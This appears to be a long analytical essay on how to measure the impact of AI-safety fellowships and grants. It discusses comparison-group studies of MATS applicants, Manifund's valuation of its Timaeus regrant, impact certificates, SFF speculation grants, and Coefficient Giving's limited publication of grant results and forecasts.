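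Later work supports the general pattern but suggests that its size varies. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a British study from 2026, also found that winners later raised more research income but otherwise showed no overall difference in output. Women who won did, however, gain in citations and influence compared with women who did not win. The Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* confirms the Dutch finding across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America. Of the early winners, 26 per cent won later funding, against 15 per cent of unsuccessful applicants. Among applicants close to the cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent. Most of the raw gap therefore came from differences between the applicants, and a funder that attributed all of it to its grants would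 have overestimated their effect several times over.

### Why one cohort is too small

Studies of this kind need many people. Suppose that half of the applicants who narrowly miss a fellowship end up in AI safety anyway, and that a place raises this to 60 per cent. For a simple comparison between two equal groups, the number needed in each is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

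The two rates are *p<sub>1</sub>* and *p<sub>2</sub>*. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the statistical power, which is the chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80 per cent. The Dutch effect was much easier to detect, since a rise from 10 to 26 per cent requires only about 87 people in each group.

MATS made about 120 offers for its summer 2026 cohort and had 63 people on the waiting list. If the fellowship raised employment from 50 to 60 per cent, comparing the two groups would have only a 25 per cent chance of detecting the rise. The chance would reach 80 per cent only if the fellowship raised employment to about 71 per cent. Smaller programmes would be even less likely to detect effects of these sizes. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, and ARENA, which teaches research engineering, takes about 30.

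A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to separate the jump at the cutoff from the slope. If the scores are spread evenly on both sides and the slope is the same on each, it needs four times as many people, or about 1,540 in each group. Using only the ranks closest to the cutoff, as Bol and colleagues did, reduces the need to model a slope but leaves fewer people from each cohort.

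Readers can mistake an inconclusive result from a small study for a failure. Suppose MATS found that 60 per cent of its summer fellows and 50 per cent of its waiting list were working in AI safety. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from 5 percentage points in the waiting list's favour to 25 in the fellows'. This result would be compatible with no effect or with one large enough to justify the whole programme, and the report should print the interval so that readers can see this.

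Pooling can solve the problem of numbers. MATS could combine its own cohorts, and about five with as many offers and waiting-list places as summer 2026 would give a simple comparison 80 per cent power. It already holds application data for five, though some of those were smaller. Several programmes could also combine their data. The study should first compare fellows with near-misses within each round of each programme, then average the differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

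$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,\hat{\tau}_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{\text{variance of } \hat{\tau}_k}$$

This avoids comparing fellows from a very selective programme with people rejected by an easier one. If ten programmes each supplied 20 fellows and 20 near-misses from each of two rounds, there would be 400 people in each group. There are plenty of applicants. Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that research programmes will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone.

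Pooling gives an average across programmes, which is a poor guide to any single one. Many people also apply to several fellowships, so someone narrowly rejected by one may be a fellow at another. Comparing fellows with these applicants is realistic for judging a single programme, but it would lead a funder deciding whether to support fellowships at all to underestimate their combined effect. The programmes would also have to agree on what counts as a success. Coefficient Giving, which judged its grants to career programmes by career changes per dollar, found that grant applicants tracked their results in very different ways and is considering shared standards.

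One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to say what they are doing now. For 770 people, that would cost $38,500, less than MATS spends on one fellow's stipend and computing.

### Lotteries

A programme could remove most of the remaining doubt by selecting applicants at random. Malengo, a non-profit that helps Ugandan students go to university in Germany, did this. Malengo (2025) reports that students with a place earned $967 a month more than the control group, whose average was $354. Excluding the programme's stipends, the gain was $843. These early results cover 318 applicants from the first three intakes, and the final sample will include at least 850.

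One reader of the audit proposed that MATS choose fellows for a single round at random from its strongest applicants. Kidd objected that every cohort matters, because he thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away. He also objected that weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer, and he called them MATS's main client. They do not want to work with people they did not choose, and MATS cannot require them to.

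Those are good reasons not to draw lots for every place. They are much weaker reasons against a lottery among applicants whom a mentor has ranked as near-equals for the last place, where MATS's own data suggest that the ranking carries little information. The programme could explain the rule in advance and, as another commenter suggested, give those who lose the draw a certificate saying that they had met the standard. But collecting enough people would take several cohorts, and the results would arrive 18 months later.

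The retrospective study avoids nearly all of these problems. It doesn't require mentors to accept anyone, doesn't weaken any cohort, and doesn't involve waiting, since fellows from 2024 and earlier have already passed the 18-month mark. The main risk is that a programme runs the analysis privately and publishes it only if it likes the result. Registering the plan in advance and giving the data to an outsider would prevent that.

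### Whether the effect at the cutoff is the one that matters

A commenter who selects participants for ML4Good raised a more basic objection. A bootcamp might take 15 people, but the organisers run it mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A regression discontinuity compares the 15th-ranked applicant with the 16th, so it can't measure the bootcamp's effect on the best three, because nobody like them was turned away.

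Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make most of its difference near the cutoff. But even if it does most to raise borderline applicants' chances of entering the field, it could still add more total value through the best ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a top fellow would produce 100 units of good research without the programme and 105 with it, while a borderline fellow would produce 5 without it and 8 with it. The programme then adds 5 units through the top fellow and 3 through the borderline one, although the top fellow's output rises by only 5 per cent and the borderline fellow's by 60 per cent.

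The disagreement depends partly on whether selectors can recognise the stars in advance. The ML4Good commenter thought they could, having never seen anyone from the bottom tenth of those admitted end up in the top tenth. But when one senior researcher looked back at 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had done best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If stars are that hard to spot, some will be among the borderline applicants, both admitted and rejected, and a large enough study would include them. Such a study would need about 430 people in each group to detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share who start an organisation.

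The study is therefore most useful to a funder deciding whether a fellowship should add places, because the extra places would go to people near the cutoff. It can't settle whether the fellowship should exist. For that question, it is more useful to investigate the most successful alumni case by case, including when each founder met their colleagues, what other offers they had, and what their mentors remember.

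Kidd's complaint was instead that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety sooner, and does not claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out. The comparison group can help here if the study counts the months each person spent working on AI safety during the 18-month period. A yes-or-no check at the end would treat someone who started a safety job in month 2 the same as someone who started in month 17.

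Current evidence on learning speed comes from participants' guesses. People on ARENA's four-week course estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 10.8 weeks. They may be right, but they had no experience of learning it alone. Some also said they had misjudged their skills at the start because they did not yet know how much there was to learn.

People also disagree about what MATS should compare itself with. Kidd has argued that many of the applicants it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who cannot find better options. He thought that without such programmes, junior researchers would realistically apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. If he is right, applicants who narrowly missed a place should be doing noticeably worse than fellows 18 months later, and MATS has the most to gain from finding out how they are doing.

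### Whether someone else would have filled the job

Even a perfect comparison of applicants would not account for replacement, in which a fellow may take a job that an equally good runner-up would otherwise have filled. None of the 17 programmes has published anything on how often this happens.

When a fellow takes a job that someone else would have filled, using a comparison group can overstate the programme's effect even more. If that other person is an applicant whom MATS narrowly rejected, the study records a success among the fellows and a failure among the rejected applicants. It would find a large effect even though the field has gained nobody. This is most likely where the two groups compete for a small number of similar jobs, as they may well do in AI safety.

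The size of the error depends on how hard the jobs are to fill. Żurek says the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers, grantmakers and people who can build organisations. Most fellowships produce junior researchers, who are in better supply. But jobs at a new organisation such as Apollo Research would not otherwise have existed. A fellow who founds an organisation may therefore add more to the field than several who take existing jobs, provided the organisation does not simply hire people away from other safety work.

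The closest thing to evidence from employers comes from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that also helps employers find candidates. It identified 15 placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. This count is more informative than a placement rate, but it does not show how good the person the employer would otherwise have hired was.

Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the chosen candidate had not applied. The manager has just compared the candidates at that point, so their memory is fresh. A manager may not want to admit that the runner-up was nearly as good, so it would also help to have records of how long posts stay open, how often employers advertise them again, how many applicants there are for each hire, and why searches fail. She is considering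 such a study and has asked employers for data.

Employers could also report a benefit that a comparison of careers would miss. A laboratory with 500 applicants may save weeks by interviewing former MATS fellows first, since MATS has already screened them and a mentor has watched them work. If the fellows would have been just as good without the programme, a comparison group would correctly show no improvement, but the laboratory would still have filled its post sooner. The hiring manager could estimate how much time this saved.

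## Manifund: valuing past grants like early investments

A comparison group needs hundreds of applicants and a wait of a year or more. Manifund has tried a much quicker method, valuing each grant by how much money the grantee later raised.

Manifund's regranting programme began in 2023 with 14 regrantors, who had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each and about $2 million in total. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away another $2 million. Most do this part-time. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because people with the right contacts know of a few good opportunities that a foundation would miss. In its 2026 appeal for donations, it adds that a handful of big successes is enough to show the programme's worth, because its giving is hits-based. The programme's main success is a grant to Timaeus.

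### The 53-fold return

Timaeus studied how structure forms inside a neural network during training, an approach called developmental interpretability. In August 2023, four regrantors gave it $143,000, its first research funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave more later that year, bringing the 2023 total to $599,700. In June 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. Coefficient Giving then awarded Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

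Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats these grants as if they were investments in a start-up. It credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of Resolution's money and compares that with what Timaeus raised in 2023:

$$\frac{0.20 \times \$160{,}000{,}000}{\$599{,}700} \approx 53 \qquad\qquad 53 \times \$143{,}000 \approx \$7.6\text{ million}$$

Manifund had spent $5.2 million on regranting by then, so it concluded that this one grant had more than paid for the whole programme. The conclusion is sensitive to nearly every number in the calculation:

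| Assumption | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Manifund's own | $7.6M |
| Only the guaranteed part of Resolution's grant counts | $5.15M |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8M |
| Timaeus gets 57% of the credit, its share of the founders | $21.8M |
| Each year's donors receive a quarter of the organisation | $3.2M |
| Adjusted for the growth of Coefficient's budget since 2024 | $1.3M |

The second row comes from Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing Resolution needs. With the guaranteed money alone, Manifund roughly breaks even.

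Manifund's 20 per cent figure is a guess. Four of Resolution's seven named founders came from Timaeus. Manifund put Timaeus's share of the team at roughly half, then cut it to 20 per cent in case much of the credit belongs to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK institute. Coefficient Giving describes Resolution as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving", which supports a cut but doesn't establish its size. The regrant pays for the programme only if Timaeus deserves at least 14 per cent of the credit. If Irving could have raised the same sum without Timaeus, Timaeus's counterfactual share would be zero.

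### Dilution and a rising market

Manifund openly assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year. This lets Manifund compare the sums raised as if they were valuations, but the comparison leaves out dilution, which reduces early investors' share of a start-up when it issues new shares to later investors.

Suppose that Timaeus had sold a quarter of itself each year. (This is an invented figure, but close to the average in a market for charitable projects that Manifund ran in 2024.) The $599,700 would have bought 25 per cent in 2023, and Manifund's part of that would have been 6 per cent. Sales of new shares in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the 6 per cent to 4.5, then 3.4, then 2.5 per cent. Resolution's $32 million for a quarter of Timaeus would value the whole of it at $128 million, and 2.5 per cent of that is $3.2 million. If *s* is the share sold each year, the general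 formula is:

$$\text{value of the stake} = \$7.6\text{ million} \times (1-s)^3$$

The regrant no longer covers the programme's $5.2 million once *s* is above about 12 per cent, though it would still be an excellent investment, worth 22 times its cost in the example.

An investor would also compare the return with the rest of the market. Coefficient Giving expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as it did in 2024. Almost any group that had early backing and survived until 2026 could raise more, whether or not its research had gone well. Dividing Manifund's figure by six to adjust for this growth leaves $1.3 million, which is nine times the cost of the regrant and a quarter of the cost of the programme.

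### What later funding measures

A deeper problem with the start-up analogy is that Resolution's $160 million is the cost of its research, whereas a company's price reflects the profits its investors expect to share. The calculation would still give 53 if the research failed and the early donors had only helped to launch an expensive project. Resolution describes its research as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail".

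Later funding is some evidence of quality, because a funder with its own staff looked at the group and decided to support it. But Resolution's only funder so far is Coefficient, which confirmed its grant six weeks after the first conversation. Timaeus has had several funders, but they did not all judge it independently. Manifund (2025) thinks that early public comments by two of its regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus to raise more from SFF. Hubinger was also an adviser to Timaeus when it launched. If each funder relies partly on the previous funder's judgement, three grants are weaker evidence than three independent assessments.

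Manifund's grant may also have changed less than its share of the money suggests. According to the proposal on Manifund, the team had already applied to SFF and to Lightspeed Grants, a related funding round. Both approved funding, and SFF (2023) lists a combined $455,400 for Timaeus, so Timaeus would probably have existed without the regrant. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland says that the early money meant they "could start months earlier". That is a real benefit, but it is not the same as creating a $32 million share of Resolution. Manifund replies that months matter greatly, because the leading AI company may be only three months ahead of its rivals when AI research becomes fully automatic. But three months gained in 2023 would help at that point only if Timaeus had kept its head start.

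In the 2023 proposal, the grantee promised to find out in six months whether developmental interpretability was a workable research programme. Timaeus gave more direct evidence in a progress report after its first four months, saying that enough important structure seemed to form in distinct stages for the approach to be viable. This is the grantee's own assessment, but outsiders can read the papers behind it.

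Timaeus' *Final update and close-out* (2026) does the same for a second, smaller Manifund grant. A donor learns more about the research from this short update than from the 53-fold return. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 for four projects and received $80,680. One project led to a position paper and further work on biases in AI training. Some ideas from another went into a paper that the UK institute funded. Timaeus did not build the backdoor detector it had proposed, although someone else successfully completed a similar project. Timaeus never started the fourth project.

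### Counting the whole portfolio

Manifund's list of top hits, like any such list, leaves out the failures. Its Timaeus calculation is fairer because it compares the estimated value of one grant with the cost of all the regrants. If that grant were worth $7.6 million, the programme would have been worth more than it cost even if every other regrant had achieved nothing.

But the test is too easy to pass. All the 2023 donors get the same 53-fold return, so the $455,400 from SFF and Lightspeed would now be worth $24.3 million. The two gave out $21.3 million in that round, to more than 100 recipients, so by Manifund's method Timaeus alone repaid that whole round too. A donor cannot use the method to judge which of the programmes chose better, or which one Timaeus needed more.

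The method also favours grants to organisations that keep raising money. One of Manifund's other hits is a $7,200 grant for five weeks of work by Rob Long, an AI consciousness researcher. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million. Another is a $335,000 grant to Apollo Research, on which Manifund estimates a tenfold return, based on a seed round of about $20 million. Manifund admits that this case is less exciting because Apollo had already received $2 million from others. The WMDP benchmark is on the same list, but a benchmark doesn't raise later funding rounds, so its return by this method would be zero.

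To value the portfolio properly, Manifund would have to choose one method before looking for the most successful grants, then apply it to every regrant, including those that produced a dataset, a career change or nothing. With dozens of grants and rough estimates of their value, the highest estimate is likely to be too high.

### Asking an AI model to rank the grants

Manifund has taken a step towards covering the whole portfolio. One of its staff asked Claude Cowork, an AI agent from Anthropic, to go through the regrants and rank the best in hindsight. He thought it did "a pretty good job", and the list of top hits consists of its first five choices and its eighth.

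The agreement between the two lists is not evidence that the ranking is accurate, because Manifund used one list to make the other. The model could also have found Manifund's own post praising the Timaeus grant. The model also depends on what is online, and the same weakness led Sempere to mistake some silent grantees of the Long-Term Future Fund for failures.

However, outsiders can check this ranking more easily than most expert judgements. Manifund publishes a dashboard of all its regrants, and the project pages include proposals and, in cases like Timaeus's, a final update. A reviewer could first repeat the ranking several times, with different models and fixed instructions, to see how stable the order is. They could then remove every mention of later fundraising from the material and rank the grants again. If the order changed completely, the model had mostly been ranking grantees by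 money raised, and its list would add little to the calculation above.

The most useful check would be to have two specialists who had not seen the ranking read the records of 30 regrants, drawn at random from the full list, and score each regrant against what was promised in its proposal. Random selection matters because the check should not be limited to obvious successes like Apollo. The model is more likely to be wrong about grants like the second one to Timaeus, where some of the work went unpublished and some became part of other projects.

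### Impact certificates

Manifund's larger aim is to pay people for having made good early grants. It complains of "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. It wants early donors to gain more influence when they turn out to be right.

Impact certificates are the most ambitious version of this idea. A project pays for its work by selling investors shares in the credit for its future results. If it succeeds, a philanthropist buys the shares from the investors. In an example from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, two people fund a campaign for an animal welfare law. The law passes, and a charity decides that it would have paid $75,000 for that result. It pays each investor $37,500, which gives them a 50 per cent profit. The charity pays only for success, so the investors choose the projects and bear the risk that they fail.

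Alexander and the prediction-market company Manifold tried this in 2023 with small projects related to forecasting, and Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* reports the outcome. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and Alexander offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation. The offers totalled $21,125, and only one project made its investors a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifund then raised the offers for two projects they especially liked, which brought the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three.

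The one clear winner was a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland. An investor had bought all of it for $300, and the judges valued it at $7,500. Despite this 25-fold return, the investors as a group lost money. Chen pointed out in the discussion on Astral Codex Ten that one project distorts the total. Investors had put $8,000 into subsidies for a betting site, 93 per cent of it from a relative of the founder. Without that project, they had spent about $26,000 for roughly the same value.

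### What the judges could and could not see

Waiting six months did remove some uncertainty. The Maryland teacher had expected about ten students and got 60, which no judge could have known in advance. But to turn 60 students into dollars, Alexander still had to forecast. He supposed that the course would run for three years and that 5 per cent of students would become committed members of the community:

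$$60 \times 3 \times 0.05 = 9$$

About half of the nine would have joined anyway. Of the remaining four or so, he imagined one pledging a tenth of their income to charity and another having a useful career, each worth perhaps $100,000. This suggested the course was worth around $100,000, but he distrusted the result, and most judges chose values between $5,000 and $10,000.

The judges disagreed most about an attempt to build an impact market for journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors who had backed Timaeus, valued it at $50,000 because he thought it had a 5 to 10 per cent chance of being worth more than $1 million. The median valuation was $1,000. Chen found this reasoning plausible, but objected that it was a bet on the future when the judges were supposed to be valuing results.

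Using the median protects a buyer from one judge's eccentric opinion, but it also discards the minority enthusiasm that hits-based funders look for. If the other four judges had averaged $1,000, the mean would have been $10,800. By contrast, one reviewer's excitement helped to justify a much larger grant from Open Philanthropy to MIRI. Alexander offered a sensible compromise in which he would either pay the $1,000 at once or judge the finished project later and pay between $0 and $10,000.

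The trial also showed that investors' choices differed from the judges' valuations. The judges saw little point in the betting subsidies, the best-funded project. Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets, because its founder had valued it at $20,000. He built it with his own money, and the judges valued it at $6,000, which would have made it one of the most valuable projects in the round.

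A second market in 2024 attracted about $50,000 for 12 projects. Manifund (2024) then reported that it had become less excited about certificates. Investors were hard to find, and it had seen no case where certificates "led to better funding decisions". In a related trial, judges valued projects for Manifold's own users every month. The best projects had received no initial investment, so Manifund thought a simple prize would have worked as well. Fewer judges took part each month, and the last valuations came a month late. Any funder that plans regular reviews of past grants should expect judges to tire in the same way, and should pay people to do the reviews.

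### Repaying early donors

A reader of Manifund (2026) suggested a simpler scheme. If a small funder gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, then $50,000 of the later grant would repay the small funder. Small funders now have a reason to wait if they expect Coefficient to pay, and repayment would give them a reason to go first, so the project could start sooner.

But the scheme rewards people for predicting Coefficient's decisions, which is useful only if those decisions are good. It would also shrink the small funder's budget over time. If Coefficient later backed six of every ten projects, the small funder would get back 60 per cent of its money, with no profit to cover the other four.

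SFF's speculation grants deal with the second problem. SFF gives about 40 people, called speculators, a combined budget of roughly $20 million, from which they can recommend a grant as soon as a week after an application. SFF's next regular round then decides how much the project should get in total and subtracts what it has already received. The round also judges how valuable the early grant was, and the speculator's budget changes accordingly:

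$$\text{new budget} = \text{old budget} - \text{grant} + m \times \text{judged value}$$

In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends a grant of $50,000. The evaluators judge it to be worth $33,000, measured against the best dollar in the round. The multiplier *m* is 3 and depends on how much the donor Jaan Tallinn wants to put into the scheme. Alice's new budget is therefore $249,000 ($200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000). At that multiplier, her budget grows if the evaluators think her grant was worth more than a third of its cost, so growth alone doesn't prove good judgement. A fairer test is whether her budget grows faster than other speculators' budgets.

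SFF calls these adjustments "impact futures", but they settle at the next round, when most projects have barely begun. They therefore measure whether a speculator agrees with the next panel. In 2023, speculators gave $885,000 to MATS, while the panels at SFF and Lightspeed recommended a total of $345,818, perhaps because they expected other donors to pay. Judged by the panels' recommendations, the speculators gave more than half a million dollars too much. But MATS has since become one of the largest training programmes in the field, so Manifund's method would count the same grant as a success.

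The panels are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF's latest round had over 200 applications and that evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is about nine minutes per application, although he spends far longer.

The joint funding platform Lightcone Commons uses a version of the same idea. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that a funder can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next quarterly round refills that person's budget instead of going to the project. Funders may then enlarge the budgets of people whose grants look especially good, and partly refill the budgets of people whose grants narrowly missed being funded in the round, but no formula requires this.

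Most of the platform's money goes through evaluators, who rank projects in the order they would fund them. Donors choose which evaluators to follow, and those who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. In later rounds, evaluators will be able to see earlier comments on returning applicants, which could become a useful record of who was right. But evaluators earn 2 per cent of the money that follows their advice, whatever the grants achieve, so they will earn more for being right only if donors use that record to choose whom to follow.

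## Coefficient Giving: what the largest funder publishes and what it keeps private

Manifund's 53-fold return depends on a single decision by Coefficient Giving, the $160 million grant to Resolution. Because one funder's decisions can affect results this much, its conclusions about its own past grants matter. Outsiders can see where most of Coefficient's money goes, but very little of what its staff think the money achieved.

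According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of the organisation's funds has a public database listing the vast majority of its grants. Entries usually appear within a few months, and staff leave a grant out only in rare cases, such as when publicity could endanger the grantee. From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants also had a page with a brief summary. Open Philanthropy's communications staff drafted these summaries soon after a grant was approved, and the staff member who had investigated the grant checked them. The pages therefore describe grantees' plans and contain little about what they later did.

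Claims about results appear mainly in the chief executive's annual letters. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, made the first three claims below, and the last comes from his letter of March 2026:

| Claim | Evidence attached |
|---|---|
| The US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic already use some of the benchmarks from a $25 million programme | The users' names, but not which benchmarks they use or what they did with the scores |
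| Graduates of MATS and similar programmes have contributed to key areas of safety research | One graduate's best-paper award at a leading AI conference |
| More people recognise the value of Epoch AI's work on AI trends | Praise in the *New York Times* |
| The funder "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" | A history of its early grants, with MATS's own figure for alumni working in the field |

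Coefficient Giving reports totals for its work outside AI safety: more than 100,000 lives saved through global health grants, and better lives for over 3 billion farm animals. Some of this difference is unavoidable. But Coefficient could count how many of its benchmark grants produced a test that anyone used, or use a source other than the fellowships to count how many of their graduates work in safety, and neither letter includes such a figure.

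The funder's account of its approach is even harder to use as evidence of results. Berger and Oehlsen list many kinds of research and policy work that they find valuable and say they have funded some of it, but not which parts. A reader therefore cannot tell the grantees' achievements from other people's.

In the most important statement about results in either letter, Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety, partly because of "disappointment with the returns to our past technical AI safety spending". He now thinks it was too slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more productive. Open Philanthropy therefore let a poor opinion of past grants, which may have been out of date, help limit the field's largest budget for some time. Berger did not say which grants had disappointed or how anyone had measured their returns. The detailed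 assessments that Open Philanthropy had published, of the Future of Life Institute's grants and of MIRI's research, were by then at least seven years old.

### What outsiders worked out from the database

Anyone can download Coefficient Giving's list of grants and add them up. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* does this and reports $28 million of technical grants for 2024, 68 per cent of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, the total fell 83 per cent, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analyst spent a few hours on the analysis, categorised most grants by name alone, and warned that there were errors.

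The count was also incomplete. Coefficient Giving has since put its technical safety grants for 2024 at $46 million. If both figures cover the same kinds of work, the analysis left out $18 million, and the share for evaluations could be from 41 per cent, if none of the missing money went to them, to 80 per cent, if all of it did. Berger's figure of roughly $25 million for benchmarks would put the share at 54 per cent, assuming all of that money went out in 2024. Spending on everything else would then still have fallen by about two-thirds since 2022.

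Some grants were probably missing because the year had not ended. Others may have been missing because donors other than Good Ventures funded them. Open Philanthropy generally left such grants out of its database to avoid taking undue credit, and Berger warned that the database therefore gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" of its work. Those donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024 and over $200 million of more than $1 billion in 2025.

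Even a complete list would not show why spending rose or fell. Spending may fall because staff have lost confidence in a type of research, or because nobody has time to investigate applications. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new technical safety team at Open Philanthropy, gave the second explanation in a public comment. He wrote that grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity", which depended on hiring people with technical knowledge. He added that when staff looked into what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised to find so few excellent projects ready to fund.

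His account and Berger's could both be true. The low spending of 2024 is some evidence that earlier grants went badly if disappointment was the main cause, but it is no evidence about their quality if the main cause was the shortage of staff. Technical grants more than tripled in 2025, after the new team had started work and Berger had changed his mind about the returns, so the later figures do not show which cause mattered more.

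### Why it publishes less than it used to

Open Philanthropy once planned to be far more open. Until September 2016, it generally published an in-depth account of most grants, and when it did not, it linked to a page explaining why. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky, 2016) announced the end of that practice.

His main reason was the effort involved. Two blog posts on why AI risk deserved philanthropic money had taken him more than 70 hours, and they still gave only an outline. Much of the case came from long conversations with experts, which a public page could not reproduce. Because readers never saw the full argument, they rarely sent useful criticism, and most of it came from specialists the funder already knew. Open Philanthropy had also begun to write its internal and public accounts separately, so writing a public one no longer helped staff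 record their own thinking.

Karnofsky also worried that publishing a policy group's plans could help its opponents, and that staff could face harassment. On AI, the funder risked looking alarmist to some people and technology-obsessed to others. He began using the word "transparency" less because he thought it implied that the funder would explain everything.

These are mostly reasons for not explaining decisions in advance. Two years later, Davis (2018) made the case against publishing results in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*. Davis wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected to review each grant in depth and publish the review, but had since found that tracking individual grants closely "isn't very informative" for a funder that takes big risks. For example, if a grant with a 50 per cent chance of success fails, staff have no particular reason to change their minds.

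Staff would instead hold an informal call with most grantees about every six months and record three kinds of information. An "update" is news that raises or lowers their expectations for a grant, such as a new hire or a published paper. A "lesson" changes how they think about giving. They would record "impact" only when reasonably confident that a major milestone had made the world better or worse, and would try to quantify it, for instance as the change in the likelihood of a global catastrophe over the next 50 years. None of Davis's examples was about AI.

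The current rules are similar. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* requires no formal written report by default, though some grants, including those to individuals, legally require one. Staff still check in with grantees about twice a year, less often or never for small grants, and examine a project's progress most closely when deciding whether to renew its funding.

Davis was right that little can be learned from one failure, but the results of a whole programme can be informative. If staff estimated that each of 200 grants had a 50% chance of meeting its goal, about 100 should succeed. If only 70 did, that would be very strong evidence that staff had been too optimistic, provided that the grants did not all fail for the same reason. The funder can learn this only by recording the results of all 200, including those that seemed uninformative on their own.

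One of Davis's examples also shows that a funder that follows up only with the grantees it renews can miss what happens after other grants end. Open Philanthropy had paid for a programme to help Haitian farmers get seasonal work in the United States. In 2016 the programme placed 58 of a planned 150, and Open Philanthropy did not renew the grant. Two of the participating farms later obtained visas for 59 Haitians without Open Philanthropy's support. Davis acknowledged in a footnote that the funder might have given up too soon, or that the grant might already have done its job.

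### Evaluations that stay inside

Kidd of MATS wrote in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had carried out "several highly detailed internal investigations" of the programme's impact and had never shared them publicly. He expected that it had done the same for its other large grantees, and that this was one reason for its confidence in them.

Kidd is well placed to know that these studies exist, but MATS also benefits if people believe that thorough evidence supports its funding. Outsiders do not know whether Coefficient's staff compared fellows with rejected applicants, how they handled alumni who didn't reply, or what they concluded. Continued support suggests that the findings were not damning, but doesn't show how large an effect the staff found.

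Kidd was responding to a complaint that no training programme had published a comparison group. He argued that a private analysis could be better than an independent one, because Coefficient employs most of the best grantmakers in AI safety and near-term measures can badly mislead people who do not know the research. A critic replied that choosing among grant proposals is a different skill from measuring what an organisation caused. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable, but thought one would be hard to hire. Another participant would have accepted Coefficient's own rough estimates for grants above $10 million, since its staff had presumably already made them.

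The two organisations also have close ties. MATS offers a placement in which fellows work on Coefficient's technical safety team. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes them as co-leading grant investigations and helping to shape future calls for proposals. Berger's wife has been a research manager at MATS since December 2025, which he disclosed in a footnote to the same letter that cites MATS's alumni figure. These ties don't mean that the private studies are biased, but they give outsiders good reason to want to see the methods, which Coefficient could publish without revealing anything about individual fellows.

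### Forecasts attached to grants

The best data the funder has published about its own judgement concern its forecasts. Staff began recording numerical predictions about grants in early 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*. When they recommend a grant, they can list predictions, each with a probability and a date, and later mark each one true or false. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyses the results for the whole organisation up to March 2022.

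By then staff had made 2,850 forecasts, of which 1,345 had come due. They had marked 382 of these true and 361 false. Another 115 had the label "not assessed", and 487 were overdue for scoring. Prieto measured the accuracy of the 743 with a clear answer using the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217, which is a little better than that. Untrained volunteers scored a similar 0.21 in their first year in a well-known forecasting tournament, though on different questions.

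The score combines two skills. Calibration means that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Resolution means telling apart the events that will happen from those that won't. Prieto reports a resolution of 0.037, where 0 is the worst possible figure and 0.25 the best. Since about half of the events happened, the score breaks down roughly as follows:

$$\underbrace{0.217}_{\text{Brier score}} \approx \underbrace{0.250}_{\text{always saying 50\%}} + \underbrace{0.004}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{0.037}_{\text{resolution}}$$

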